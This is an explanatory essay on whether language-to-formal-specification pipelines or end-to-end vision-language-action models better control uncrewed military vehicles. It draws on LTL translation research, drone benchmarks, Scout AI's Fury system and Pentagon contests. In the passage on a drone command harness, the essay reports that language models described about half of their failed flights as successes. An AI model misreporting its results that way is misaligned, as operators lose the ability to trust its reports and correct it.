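# Can language-to-specification pipelines compete with end-to-end models in controlling uncrewed military vehicles?

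## Two ways to turn a spoken order into vehicle behaviour

Uncrewed military vehicles are aircraft, ground robots and boats that operate with nobody on board. Most still need at least one trained person each, who steers by remote control for all but the simplest tasks. Armed forces would like a soldier to be able to give an order in ordinary English and have software work out what one vehicle, or a whole group, should do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made it much easier for software to interpret such orders. Engineers still disagree about how to turn an order into movement, and they have two main designs.

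In a translate-then-execute pipeline, a language model turns the order into a formal specification, a statement of the task in a language with exact meaning. Separate software then finds and carries out a plan that satisfies the specification. In an end-to-end model, a single trained network maps camera images and the order directly to movements. Engineers can check the pipeline's plan against the order before anything moves, but with an end-to-end model they don't have to list in advance every object, place and action that an order might mention.

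One order is enough to show how the two approaches differ. In January 2026 the US Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, opened a prize contest for software that commands groups of vehicles. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the guidance for companies included sample commands, including one for the vehicles to "hold position", save their batteries and wait for a new task unless a threat crossed Line Bravo, the kind of line commanders draw on a map.

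### From sentence to formula

A pipeline has four tasks, which *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) calls lifting, grounding, translation and verification. Some systems ground before they translate and others after. Grounding after translation is easier to follow.

Lifting replaces the phrases that stand for conditions with placeholders, so the order becomes "prop_1, prop_2, and wait for prop_3, unless prop_4". A language model can then work on the logical structure of the sentence without any information about drones or lines.

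Translation turns the skeleton into a formula. A common target is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for stating what must hold over time. LTL treats time as a series of steps, and at each step every condition is either true or false. Besides AND, OR, NOT and IMPLIES, it has a few operators that concern time:

- ALWAYS p: p is true at this step and every later one.
- EVENTUALLY p: p is true at this step or some later one.
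- p UNTIL q: q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it.
- p WEAK-UNTIL q: the same, except that q may never come, in which case p has to stay true for good. Written out, this is (p UNTIL q) OR (ALWAYS p).

The word "unless" calls for WEAK-UNTIL, since the threat may never appear. The skeleton therefore becomes (prop_1 AND prop_2) WEAK-UNTIL (prop_4 OR prop_3).

If a language model wrote UNTIL here, the formula would be valid but would also require that a threat eventually cross the line or a new task eventually arrive. The vehicle controls neither event, so no planner could guarantee the result. This is why *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) counts a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the formula the user intended. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly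 translated 91 percent of robot errands and 74 percent of sentences with more complex time patterns. GPT-6 Astra scored within three points of it on both. The paper's own translator, small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi 5 (a cheap single-board computer), managed 80 and 66 percent. On commands for a mine rover with a fixed list of 36 conditions, though, the small translator reached 95 percent and Claude 97. A narrow, fixed vocabulary closes most of the gap, which is encouraging for military use, where many orders follow set forms.

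Grounding ties each placeholder to something that the vehicle's software can recognise or do. In *GinSign* (2025), English, Walker and colleagues take the available vocabulary from what they call a system signature: a list of types, of constants (particular things of those types) and of predicates. A predicate is a true-or-false condition, often with slots to fill. For the worked order the signature might contain the types "contact" and "line", the constant line_bravo and the predicate crossed(contact, line). GinSign picks the predicate first and then fills its slots with constants of the right type, which rules out nonsense such as a line crossing a contact. Basic LTL has no way to express "any threat", so an engineer has to fold that into the condition itself: "crossed" is true once at least one threat is past Line Bravo. With short names for the other three conditions, the order now reads:

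`(hold AND low_power) WEAK-UNTIL (crossed OR new_task)`

For some time grounding was the weak step. In the 2025 benchmark by English and colleagues, the best translation component got every lifted sentence right in all three test settings. When the same system also had to ground the placeholders, 46 to 60 percent of its final formulas were correct. The difficulty was everyday vocabulary, and in a simulated warehouse the best general-purpose language model tested matched only about a third of the phrases to the right condition. *GinSign* later reported 95.5 percent accuracy for complete, grounded formulas, using a small classifier in place of a large language model. Grounding therefore looks tractable, at least where someone has written down the signature.

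Verification is the step that justifies the other three. The software represents the vehicle and its surroundings as a finite set of states, the possible moves between them, and a label on each state that lists the conditions true there. It then checks whether every path through those states satisfies the formula. If some path fails, the tool can return it as a counterexample. Planning software can also start from the formula and construct a controller that satisfies it on every path. The same check works on a recording of what a vehicle actually did. These are some possible courses of events under the worked order:

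| What happens | With UNTIL | With WEAK-UNTIL |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle holds at low power for good; no threat and no task ever come | violated | satisfied |
| It holds at low power for an hour, then a new task arrives | satisfied | satisfied |
| It wanders off before either event | violated | violated |
| It holds at low power, a threat crosses, and it goes on holding | satisfied | satisfied |
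| It holds at low power, a threat crosses, and it opens fire | satisfied | satisfied |

### What the order leaves open

The bottom two rows of the table show a gap in the order, which releases the vehicle from its post when a threat crosses the line but gives no instruction for what comes next. A human sentry would know what to do from training and standing orders. A planner that has only this formula may do anything after the crossing, because any behaviour satisfies it. Somebody has to add a second clause, for example ALWAYS (crossed IMPLIES EVENTUALLY reported), and perhaps a third that forbids the use of weapons without a further order. Even then, a report three hours late would satisfy the formula, because EVENTUALLY sets no deadline. To require a report "within thirty seconds", engineers use related languages such as signal temporal logic, which deals with continuous time and measured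 quantities.

A less obvious gap is that the formula requires the vehicle to hold forever if neither event comes. A ground robot might manage that for a long while, but a hovering drone cannot, and a checker whose model includes the battery would find the path on which it runs flat. The commander then has to choose whether the drone may land where it is or fly home at some level of charge. That question is sensible to raise before take-off, but it isn't apparent from the English sentence.

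The conditions leave other choices open, such as how far the vehicle may drift and still count as holding, and whether the crossing ends the duty to save power or only the duty to stay put. The formula above ends both duties, which is one reading of the English and possibly not the commander's. Writing the order as a formula doesn't determine which reading is right, but someone has to choose one, and the formula records that choice.

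The word "threat" is harder. A labelling function takes the state of the system and returns the conditions that are true in it, as Schön and colleagues set out. For "hold", it only has to compare the vehicle's position with its assigned spot. For "crossed", a perception system has to detect an object, judge whether it is hostile and place it on the correct side of a line that exists only on a map. That system is usually itself a trained network. If it mistakes a farmer's truck for an armoured vehicle, the formula releases the drone, and if it misses a real attacker, the drone goes on holding. In both cases the drone follows the formula exactly. The proof covers only the step from labels to behaviour, so it guarantees the right behaviour only when the labels are correct.

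### The same order inside a vision-language-action model

The end-to-end designs that matter most here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on networks already trained on large collections of images and text. Some papers, including *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025), also use the term for systems that write code for a separate controller to run. In the narrower sense, the network itself produces the movements. It has three parts, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes as universal among modern models.

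The vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred "tokens", lists of numbers that each summarise one patch of the picture. The language backbone, a large language model, takes in those tokens together with the words of the order. In openly available systems it typically has 2 to 7 billion parameters, according to the textbook chapter *Physical AI* (2026). The action decoder converts the backbone's internal numbers into commands for the robot.

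The decoder in OpenVLA, a widely used open model for robot arms, divides the range of each movement into 256 bins and treats each bin as a word. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that OpenVLA's designers overwrote the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary, so that the model outputs a movement the way it would output a sentence. Many newer models use flow matching instead. In training, the designers blend random noise x₀ with a demonstrated series of actions x₁ to get (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. In use, the network starts from noise and follows its predictions, in a few steps, to a smooth series of actions.

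Either way, recent models tend to produce a short run of actions at a time, known as an action chunk. *UAV-Flow++* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one example, FlowVLA, a drone model built at Beihang University in Beijing. FlowVLA takes in the first image of the flight, the current image, the drone's position and heading written as text, and the instruction. It outputs ten target positions, each with a heading, spaced a fifth of a second apart, which makes forty numbers for two seconds of flight. It then receives new images and produces another forty. After training on human piloting and then practising in a simulator, FlowVLA completed 93 percent of 273 simulated test flights, most of them short manoeuvres such as approaching a car or passing an object on a given side. Other drone models differ in the details. For example, the model in *AerialVLA* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026)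 outputs continuous motion commands and a landing signal.

Suppose FlowVLA received the Line Bravo order. "Hold position" resembles the hover commands that make up about a tenth of the 30,692 real flights in the dataset from which its designers selected its real-world training examples. None of the dataset's eight classes of manoeuvre covers saving power or waiting for an event, and a line on a map is not visible in a camera image. A larger model with a map among its inputs and a broader training set might well handle the order. But even a model that behaved perfectly would output only positions and headings, and nothing inside it would be labelled "crossed" or "new_task". An engineer watching the drone hover could not tell from the output whether it would react when a threat appeared, as the second half of the order requires.

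Some evidence suggests that this worry is realistic. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions of two leading models for robot arms, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, at 10,000 sampled moments from recorded tasks. Neither model has a separate grounding module, so any link between a word and an object is implicit in the network's internal numbers. Reversing directions ("left" for "right") or leaving the instruction empty strongly affected the models' actions, while naming an object absent from the scene had comparatively little effect. The study measured how much the words affect the actions, not whether the models interpret them correctly, and robot arms on a table differ considerably from drones in a field. Still, it suggests that a drone given an order about a line that does not exist could fly without hesitation or warning.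 A pipeline can also ground a phrase to the wrong line, but the mistake then appears in a formula, where a person or a program can find it.

Engineers can compare a VLA's target positions with fixed limits such as the edge of a permitted zone, which is the idea behind safety filters. This check cannot show whether the vehicle is obeying the order, because the order exists in the system only as English text and as activity inside the network.

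### Translation without a formal layer

Much of the practical work on language-controlled drones follows neither design. A language model turns the order into a program, or calls ready-made software functions such as "take off" and "fly to this point", and a conventional autopilot does the flying. This arrangement lacks a formal layer, the part of a system that holds a specification of the task and checks plans or actions against it, though it looks like a pipeline and people often describe it as one.

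The distinction is easy to miss because program code is also exact. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) arranges language-controlled robots along a spectrum from logic to end-to-end networks and puts code on the formal side. It also distinguishes goal-based representations, which would express "avoid the red room" as the condition NOT red_room, from action-based ones, which would list moves such as north, north, west, west. The list may well avoid the room, but nobody can establish that without a statement of what it was supposed to achieve. For the Line Bravo order, a language model might write a loop that commands a hover, queries the threat detector once a second and stops when it gets a positive answer. If the loop never checks for new tasks, the program runs without error but disobeys the order, and there is no formula that would show this.

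In *AeroGen*, Astu and Simmhan (2026) had a language model write drone programs for five missions that combined flight with image analysis. Success rose from 8 to 100 percent when they supplied the exact function definitions, the flight limits and current information about the drone and its surroundings. This is a large gain in reliability, but it doesn't prove that the next program will be correct. According to *PEACE* (2026), a paper on drone planning, most earlier designs have one of two drawbacks. Some produce free-form code or a custom language that engineers must validate afresh for every mission. Others call the language model again at every step, which delays control of the drone. In *PEACE*, the model fills in a structured mission plan, and each motion command goes through an independent safety service. This design is tidier, but the service examines motions without a formal statement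 of the order to compare them with.

The most thorough test of the approach, Ramos Silva and Burke's *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), gave language models 98 functions for flying drones and scored the results from flight records. One mission was to hold position for about ten seconds. The models came within two seconds of that in 26 of 110 trials and broke off before eight seconds in 53. A language model has no clock and can register time passing only between function calls, so it is very poorly suited to an order to wait. Of 124 failed flights, the models reported 62 as successes. The fixed checks around the models did better. A geofence, which is a boundary enforced by ordinary software, refused every command that would have taken an aircraft out of its zone. As with a VLA, these checks keep the aircraft in its zone but do not ensure that it waits as ordered.

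### What "competitive" means

A pipeline can compete with a VLA without beating it at everything. Its competitiveness depends on how much performance, speed or money a buyer gives up to keep the vehicle's behaviour checkable. The buyer can gain overall if checking catches enough mistakes to improve the results. Five measures are relevant to this trade-off.

- *Tasks completed* is the share of orders that the vehicle carries out as the commander meant them. The score has to come from records of what the vehicle did, given how often the language models in the drone trials reported failures as successes. A correct formula is only part of the way there, because the planner, the perception system and the motors can all still fail.

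- *Adaptation to surprise* concerns whatever nobody listed beforehand. Smoke hides the ground around Line Bravo, or the thing that crosses it is a friendly vehicle under tow. A pipeline can respond only through the conditions in its signature. An end-to-end model has no such list to run out of, but its response depends on how far its training carries over to the new scene.

- *Reaction time on available hardware* differs in kind between the designs. A pipeline needs its language model once per order, and after that the planner and controller run without it. A VLA runs its large network again for every chunk of actions. FlowVLA's does not fit on the drone, so it runs on a ground station and depends on a radio link. The Pentagon guidance requires software that works through patchy connections and may later have to run with no access to the cloud.

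- *Cost of development* falls in different places. For a pipeline, specialists write the signature, build a detector for each condition and model the vehicle. For a VLA, somebody collects demonstrations: Yang and colleagues used certified pilots with more than 800 hours of flying each. Fitting a model to a new machine costs more again. When Hochedel and Lalonde adapted OpenVLA to an industrial arm, it looked promising on recorded data and moved erratically on the real robot, partly because of small mismatches in coordinate frames, timing and image processing.

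- *Acceptance by commanders and testers* is the hardest to put a number on. Testers need some ground for signing a system off, and commanders need to trust it with an order and then leave it alone. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, asks for a human who "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". A formula can supply part of the "why", for those able to read it. Few commanders read temporal logic, so somebody would have to translate it back into English for them, and that translation can go wrong as well.

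## The view that models acting directly will win

Advocates of end-to-end models usually criticize what they call the hand-engineered stack, which consists of separate programs for perception, planning and control, connected by interfaces that engineers design. A translate-then-execute pipeline is such a stack, with its formal specification as one of the interfaces. The criticism therefore applies to it, although few of the experiments behind the criticism include such a pipeline.

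Supporters of this view argue that war keeps producing situations nobody listed in advance. A vehicle that relies on a list will fail in them, and engineers cannot extend the list as fast as an enemy changes tactics. A model that acts directly, they say, is trained on an enormous range of images, text and driving, which probably includes something similar. When the model does fail, its developers can train it on the failure.

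### What a specification leaves out

A sample instruction that Xu and colleagues give for the drone model AerialVLA illustrates the problem. The drone must find a blue and white car, partly camouflaged by rocks, in a barren, rocky landscape with distant mountains. An engineer preparing a pipeline could provide conditions for colour, vehicle type and being near rocks, but "partly camouflaged" is harder to define, and few engineers would think of including the mountains. A human pilot could use all of these details and, knowing that the car is half hidden, might fly lower and look twice before moving on.

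A planner that receives only labels loses information about the scene. If the labelling function L returns the same conditions for two different scenes, so that L(s) = L(s′), the planner has to treat them alike. With k true-or-false conditions there are at most 2^k combinations, so the 36 conditions of the mine rover in the previous section allow about 69 billion. But if none of them concerns smoke, no combination distinguishes a clear track from a track under smoke. Orders lose information in the same way, because two sentences that translate to the same formula lead to the same plan, even if a soldier would have heard more urgency in one of them.

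Xu and colleagues argue that separating perception from control discards fine visual cues that matter for stable flight. They say it also adds delay and leaves the movements to a low-level controller that has no information about what the objects in view are.

End-to-end models also discard information. AerialVLA shrinks its two camera views to fit into a single image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each view keeps only 112 rows. After that crude reduction, training determines which details affect the drone's movements, based on what helped the model reproduce the actions of human pilots. In a pipeline, an engineer makes that choice before the mission. Defenders of formal specifications can answer that they leave details out deliberately, because a short list of conditions makes checking possible. The argument about lost information is therefore strong for tasks such as searching for something half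 hidden, where success depends on details that are hard to list, but weak for orders such as staying out of a zone.

### Scale, prior knowledge and retraining

Hand-built interfaces also limit how far a system can improve. More data will make a pipeline's detectors more accurate, but a pipeline built to detect 36 conditions can't report any others until engineers extend its vocabulary by hand. An end-to-end model doesn't need this step, so its makers expect it to keep improving as they add data and enlarge the network.

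The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the general version of this argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held progress back. General methods that could use more computing power then overtook these programs. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of the company Physical Intelligence expect robotics to go the same way. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, they argue that a lack of intelligence, rather than of good hardware, has held robots back, and that larger models with more varied data will supply it.

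Sutton's essay is a stronger argument against the hand-written vocabulary than against planning. He identifies learning and search as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computing power, and software that looks for a plan satisfying a formula is doing search.

Even the vocabulary may not stay hand-written. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, describe two approaches in the field. Some researchers train networks that output actions, while others build agents that write a robot's skills as program code and revise the code after seeing how it performed. Their comparison lists ten VLAs, including OpenVLA and π0.5, as unable to learn from their own experience once released, and several recent code-writing agents as able to. The survey deals mainly with robot arms, and code is not a formal specification. Still, the contrast between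 a model that learns and a pipeline that doesn't is weaker than it was a few years ago.

Advocates put at least as much weight on what a model has learned before anyone trains it to drive or fly. Collin Otis co-founded Scout AI, a startup that builds VLAs for military vehicles. In TechCrunch's *Coby Adcock’s Scout AI raises $100 million to train its models*, he compares a VLA to a person who picks up a drone controller for the first time. That person can learn to fly in minutes because they only have to learn "how to connect your prior knowledge to these couple little joysticks". In Defense One's *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital*, James Gadea of Booz Allen Ventures, an investor in the company, applies the argument to the battlefield, where he expects VLAs to cope better with the "long tail of edge cases", meaning the many situations that are each too rare to plan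 for.

The difficulty is that knowledge in the language backbone does not necessarily affect the model's actions, as Wulff and Cangelosi's robot-arm tests suggest. A model can have ample information about tanks even when the word "tank" in its order has little effect on how it drives.

The final argument for end-to-end models is that they adapt faster. When a modular stack meets a new vehicle or kind of terrain, engineers may have to revise several modules and the connections between them, whereas the makers of a single model can collect examples and retrain it. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, who founded the self-driving company Wayve, describes a system that adapts to new vehicles and cities in weeks. "In autonomy, iteration speed is everything," Otis told Flaherty in *Swarm control*. Kendall and Otis both run companies that sell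 such systems, and retraining does not always go so smoothly, as Hochedel and Lalonde found with their industrial arm.

### AerialVLA: removing the guide and the detector

AerialVLA, which Xu and colleagues published in March 2026, tests part of this case by removing two hand-built aids from a drone navigation system. The first is "oracle guidance", which earlier systems on the same simulated benchmark relied on. At each step, the software gave them a hint such as "turn right", which it derived from a recorded ideal route. A real mission has no such route. The second, which some earlier systems also used, is a separate object detector that decides when the drone has found its target and should land.

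At each step the model takes in a front view, a downward view, a description of the target and one of seven rough directions in words, from "straight ahead" to "to your left rear". It then outputs three whole numbers from 0 to 98, which represent forward movement of up to 5 metres, a climb or descent of up to 5 metres, and a turn of up to 180 degrees either way. For height and turn, 49 is the midpoint and means no change, so "00 49 49 LAND" means stay in place and land. A conventional flight controller still keeps the aircraft stable.

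Xu and colleagues trained the model to imitate 7,922 flights by human pilots. A test flight counts as a success if it ends within 20 metres of the target. The strongest earlier system, LongFly, is also a trained model, but it has separate modules that keep track of past views and positions. These are the results, in percent of flights:

| Test | LongFly: came within 20 m | LongFly: ended within 20 m | AerialVLA: came within 20 m | AerialVLA: ended within 20 m |
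|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar environments (1,418 flights) | 66 | 36 | 58 | 48 |
| New kinds of target (629 flights) | 65 | 44 | 65 | 57 |
| New maps (958 flights) | 30 | 11 | 53 | 38 |

In familiar environments, LongFly passed near the target more often than AerialVLA but frequently failed to stop there, so much of AerialVLA's lead in that test comes from the decision to land. This fits the claim that splitting navigation from recognition loses something useful. On new maps, AerialVLA was well ahead on both measures. This result matters most to the argument because an army cannot choose to fight only where it has trained its drones. Both systems did better with new kinds of target than in the familiar test, so the flights with new targets may have been easier.

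Variations on AerialVLA's design give some support to the argument from prior knowledge. The model writes its movements as ordinary numbers, whose order and size its language model has already learned. When Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers with newly invented symbols, success on new maps fell from 38 to 27 percent. Another variation is hard to reconcile with the argument from scale. Using five camera views instead of two cut success on new maps to 22 percent, apparently because the extra images led the model to memorise backgrounds. With fewer than 8,000 training flights, a human decision about what the model should see still made a large difference. Sutton's argument concerns the long run, and nobody has yet collected enough drone flights to show when scale begins to outweigh such decisions.

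The experiment is also limited as evidence against pipelines. None of the rival systems contained a formal specification, so it compares one trained model with other trained models that have more parts. Direct comparisons with planners are rarer, and a later section covers them. All the flights were in a simulator, where human pilots succeeded 95 percent of the time in the familiar environments. The rough direction also helps considerably. A drone's sensors can supply its position and heading, but the software also needs a target's approximate location to calculate the target's bearing, and a crew searching for a hidden vehicle may not have that location.

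Using human pilots to fly training flights is expensive. Drone researchers have since tried a cheaper method, in which an existing controller flies the task and a compact vision-language-action (VLA) model learns from the recordings. The controller may itself be trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. In simulation, the resulting models followed varied commands and handled combinations of targets that were not in their training data. This method makes it easier to combine many skills in one model, but researchers must first have a controller for each skill.

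### Scout AI and the Fury model

Scout AI is the most complete military example of this view. Otis, a former executive at the self-driving truck company Kodiak, founded it with Colby Adcock in 2024. According to TechCrunch, Otis left conventional autonomy after realising that the system Kodiak had built was not intelligent enough for an unpredictable war zone. An unmarked trail has none of the lanes, signs or rules of the road found on a motorway. Adcock came to the idea while on the board of Figure, a humanoid robot maker run by Adcock's brother, which was already using VLAs.

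In August 2025 the company won a US Army contract to install its model, Fury, on Infantry Squad Vehicles, light trucks for carrying soldiers. In its announcement, Scout AI (2025) called Fury "fully learned" and "camera-only" and contrasted it with "legacy, hand-engineered autonomy stacks". The contract covers 16 months of work, after which the Army may buy up to $150 million of units. Two competitors, Forterra and Overland AI, received awards in the same programme. The Army scheduled the demonstration and evaluation for May 2026 and said it wanted to assess reliability, among other things (U.S. Army, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*).

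In April 2026, a TechCrunch reporter visited the company's training ground on a military base in central California. Drivers there spend eight-hour shifts in four-seat all-terrain vehicles on steep, sandy trails. They log each time they have to take over from the software, and engineers use the logs to improve the model. After earlier work on civilian vehicles and six weeks of training on these, Fury drove the reporter round a 6.5-kilometre loop. It kept to the right on wide trails and to the middle on narrow ones, as its human drivers do. Several times it slowed abruptly, which the reporter attributed to confusion. It could handle trails but was not ready to drive fully off-road.

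That is respectable progress for six weeks, and it supports the claim that a pretrained model needs relatively little driving data to get started. The company itself only hypothesizes that the same modest amount of data, with simulation added, can produce a fully capable driver. Fury could not yet handle open country with no trail, which is the hardest case for any hand-written list.

In the best-known demonstration of Fury, in February 2026, the model sent instructions to the vehicles' own software instead of controlling the vehicles directly. Scout AI filmed a ground vehicle and several drones carrying out a single high-level order from a commander. The drones destroyed their target, according to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*. According to Flaherty, the model in the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator software reads the technical documentation for each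 vehicle, draws up a mission plan and submits it to a human for approval. It then sends each vehicle structured instructions in the format its own software accepts, leaving the flight controllers and driving software unchanged. Once a drone has identified the target vehicle, the orchestrator redirects the others and then assesses the damage.

This is a layered system, much like the function-calling drones of the previous section, although Scout AI presents it as the work of a VLA. Neither Flaherty nor the company describes a formal specification. NextGen Defense reports that Fury verifies mission plans before it assigns roles, which could mean anything from a mathematical proof to a second check by the same model. The demonstration is good evidence that a language-based model can coordinate several real vehicles through a strike, but it provides no evidence on whether a single network should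 control their movements.

The name Fury thus covers both a model that drives and an orchestrator that gives orders, and even the driving model has conventional software around it. TechCrunch found that Scout's full system includes other kinds of AI and deterministic components, which always produce the same output from the same input. It also reported that no company had yet deployed a VLA operationally. Stuart Young, who had managed off-road autonomy research at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, considered the technology good enough for experiments with soldiers in the field. Some have begun at Fort Hood in Texas, where the Army's 1st Cavalry Division has been training with products from Scout and 19 other autonomy companies. When it next deploys, in 2027, the division expects to take the products that perform well.

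Investment has grown faster than military use. Scout raised $100 million from investors in April 2026, when its military development contracts totalled $11 million. Its executives expect the first jobs to be fairly modest, such as carrying water and ammunition to distant posts or following a crewed truck in a convoy. Lieutenant Colonel Nick Rinaldi, who supervises the company's work for the Army Applications Laboratory, told TechCrunch that VLAs are promising for reasoning about threats. He also thought automated targeting was unlikely in the near term outside constrained environments.

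### Independence from radio links is a separate matter

Some writing about military autonomy sounds like support for end-to-end models but is about operating without outside help. *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (Goncharuk, 2025) urges the United States and its allies to abandon "legacy concepts" of autonomy before Russia and China get further ahead. Goncharuk chaired Ukraine's AI Committee from 2019 to 2023 and now runs a company that develops autonomous systems for drones and robots. For Goncharuk, a system is truly autonomous only if its onboard sensors and software can complete an entire mission without human instructions, satellite navigation or any other outside data.

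The reasons for this view come largely from the war in Ukraine. Russian jamming has made weapons that depend on GPS far less effective. Drone pilots are scarce, and new ones need at least three months of training to reach a basic level. Nearly 47 percent of Ukrainian ground-robot missions deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded, and a remote-controlled vehicle that loses its link to the operator can leave a casualty stranded under fire.

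This is a strong case for vehicles that can work alone, but either design could work with or without a radio link. A pipeline that translates the order before departure and carries its planner on board needs no link afterwards, while FlowVLA, an end-to-end model that runs on a ground station, needs one. What can run on a vehicle depends on its computing hardware, which a later section covers.

Goncharuk recommends modular systems with open standards, so that armed forces can replace sensors, computers and algorithms separately. The state of the art changes every 18 to 24 months, and no military can afford to replace its whole inventory that often. A stack with well-defined interfaces suits this advice at least as well as a single network does.

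One part of the essay does favour trained models. Within five years, Goncharuk wants machines that choose their own missions, such as an uncrewed submersible that detects an enemy ship and decides to shadow it. A language model would then have no order to translate. Commanders could still write formal limits on what the submersible may do, but the decision to follow a particular ship would have to come from something else, most likely a trained model.

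### Testing behaviour that nobody wrote down

Flexible behaviour is hard to test because it is hard to predict. Fury keeps to the right on wide trails because the drivers it learned from did. As advocates promise, nobody had to write that rule, but its exceptions aren't written down either, so testers have to run the vehicle to find out what it will do when the right-hand edge has collapsed or may be mined. AerialVLA has a milder form of the same problem. When dense trees hid the target on an unfamiliar map, the drone tended to hover. Xu and colleagues call this safe, and it is in a simulator, but a drone that hovers within sight of an enemy is easy to shoot down.

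Testing by trial takes a long time. If each mission fails independently with probability p, the chance of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that p is below one in a thousand, testers need 0.999^n to be no more than 0.05, which requires about 3,000 missions without a failure. The result holds only for conditions like those in the tests, and only for the version tested, because retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere, including in situations it used to handle well. Two of the advocates' promises therefore conflict, since a model that its makers retrain every few weeks may never complete 3,000 missions in one version. The arithmetic also applies to a pipeline's trained detectors, but testers can examine those one condition at a time.

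One answer advocates give is that pipelines are less predictable than they look, because a pipeline's proof doesn't cover situations outside its list of conditions. They argue that a model that usually does something sensible in a strange situation is safer than a system whose guarantee no longer applies. This is persuasive if strange situations are common and the model's guesses are good. AerialVLA scored 38 percent on new maps, which is far better than its rivals but still far from good.

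Otis also likens the model to a recruit. Armies take in 18-year-olds with a general education, train them and give them weapons, without proof of what any of them will do. Jay Adams, a retired Army captain who leads Scout's operations team, adds that a machine is unlikely to shoot out of fear. The comparison is only partly fair, because copies of a model are identical, unlike recruits. If one vehicle mistakes a certain kind of shadow for a ditch, all of them will, and an enemy who discovers this can use it against the whole fleet.

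A more practical answer is to bring in outside examiners, as Scout did for the Army contract when it hired Edge Case Research to validate its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It can draw on test results, operating limits and human supervision, so it doesn't require anyone to explain what happens inside the network. It must specify where the vehicle will operate, and a narrower specification makes the argument easier. Safety is much easier to argue for a convoy route than for open country, where the advocates' claims for flexibility matter most.

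Scout also sets limits outside its models. Adams told TechCrunch that the company can program its armed drones to attack only within a set geographic area, or only after a human confirms. These rules are exact, and enforcing them doesn't require understanding the network. An advocate of end-to-end models can accept them and still hold that a trained model should do the driving and searching, but ordinary software and a person then decide where a drone may attack and whether it needs permission.

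## The view that translated, checkable orders remain the better design

Defenders of the translate-then-execute pipeline would translate the whole order into a formal specification, not just a geographic limit on attacks. They argue that this is safer because software can check a plan against the specification. They also argue that a vehicle with this formal layer should complete more of its orders than one without, because language models miss parts of long or conditional orders and a planner working from a specification does not. If they are right, the pipeline's assurance cost (the performance, speed or money a buyer gives up to keep behaviour checkable) is negative.

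### What the planner guarantees

The guarantee is that every path the vehicle executes satisfies the formula, provided that the map is correct, the vehicle moves as its model predicts, and the software labels each predicate true exactly when it is true. This covers what the formula states, which may differ from what the commander meant. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes such claims as relative to the translated specification, its grounding and the modelled actions. The conditions are hard to meet, and Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, count perfect models of the robot and its environment among the assumptions that do not hold in practice.

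A conditional guarantee is still useful, because it limits the ways a mission can fail. Suppose the formula misstates 2 percent of orders, wrong labels spoil 3 percent of missions, and errors in the map or the vehicle model spoil 1 percent. Planning adds no errors of its own, so as long as a plan exists, at least 94 percent of missions go as the commander intended, whether or not these errors tend to occur together. Testers can measure each of these rates separately, whereas with an end-to-end model they can measure only the total failure rate. Their tests of a vehicle detector also count towards every later order that mentions vehicles.

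Planning from a formula also lets the software detect and refuse an impossible order. If a commander tells a drone to search the barn before the house and the house before the barn, no path can satisfy the formula. Liang, Dai and Vasile (2026), in *ViTL*, convert each formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that tracks how much of the order the robot has completed. If no route through the diagram leads to completion, their software rejects the command before the robot moves. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) adds an explanation for the operator. The software identifies which parts of the formula the vehicle cannot achieve, and a language model turns them into a request to change the order. An end-to-end model has no comparable test, so the vehicle may start moving in response to an impossible order.

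A commander or legal adviser can review the formula before launch, ideally as example sequences of events rather than symbols. After the mission, software can check whether the vehicle's log satisfies the same formula.

New orders also take little work, because a task that uses existing predicates needs a new formula but no new demonstrations. In *As You Wish* (2026), Zuzuárregui and Carpin moved a planner for farm robots from orchards to vegetable fields by adding four actions to the existing five. They also supplied the field's boundary, a table of compass directions and a three-line guide to the seeding tool. The missions ran only in simulation, and somebody has to write the software behind each new action. Even so, training AerialVLA for one kind of task took thousands of piloted flights.

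### LTLCodeGen, from speech to path

*LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) turns a spoken sentence into a finished path for a wheeled robot. Before it receives any order, the robot explores its surroundings with a camera and a range sensor. One program estimates the robot's position, another labels the objects in each image, and a third combines the results into a map, which the software flattens into a grid. Each cell is free, unobserved, or occupied by either a known class of object or something unidentified. The predicate for "chair" is true whenever the robot is within a set distance of a chair.

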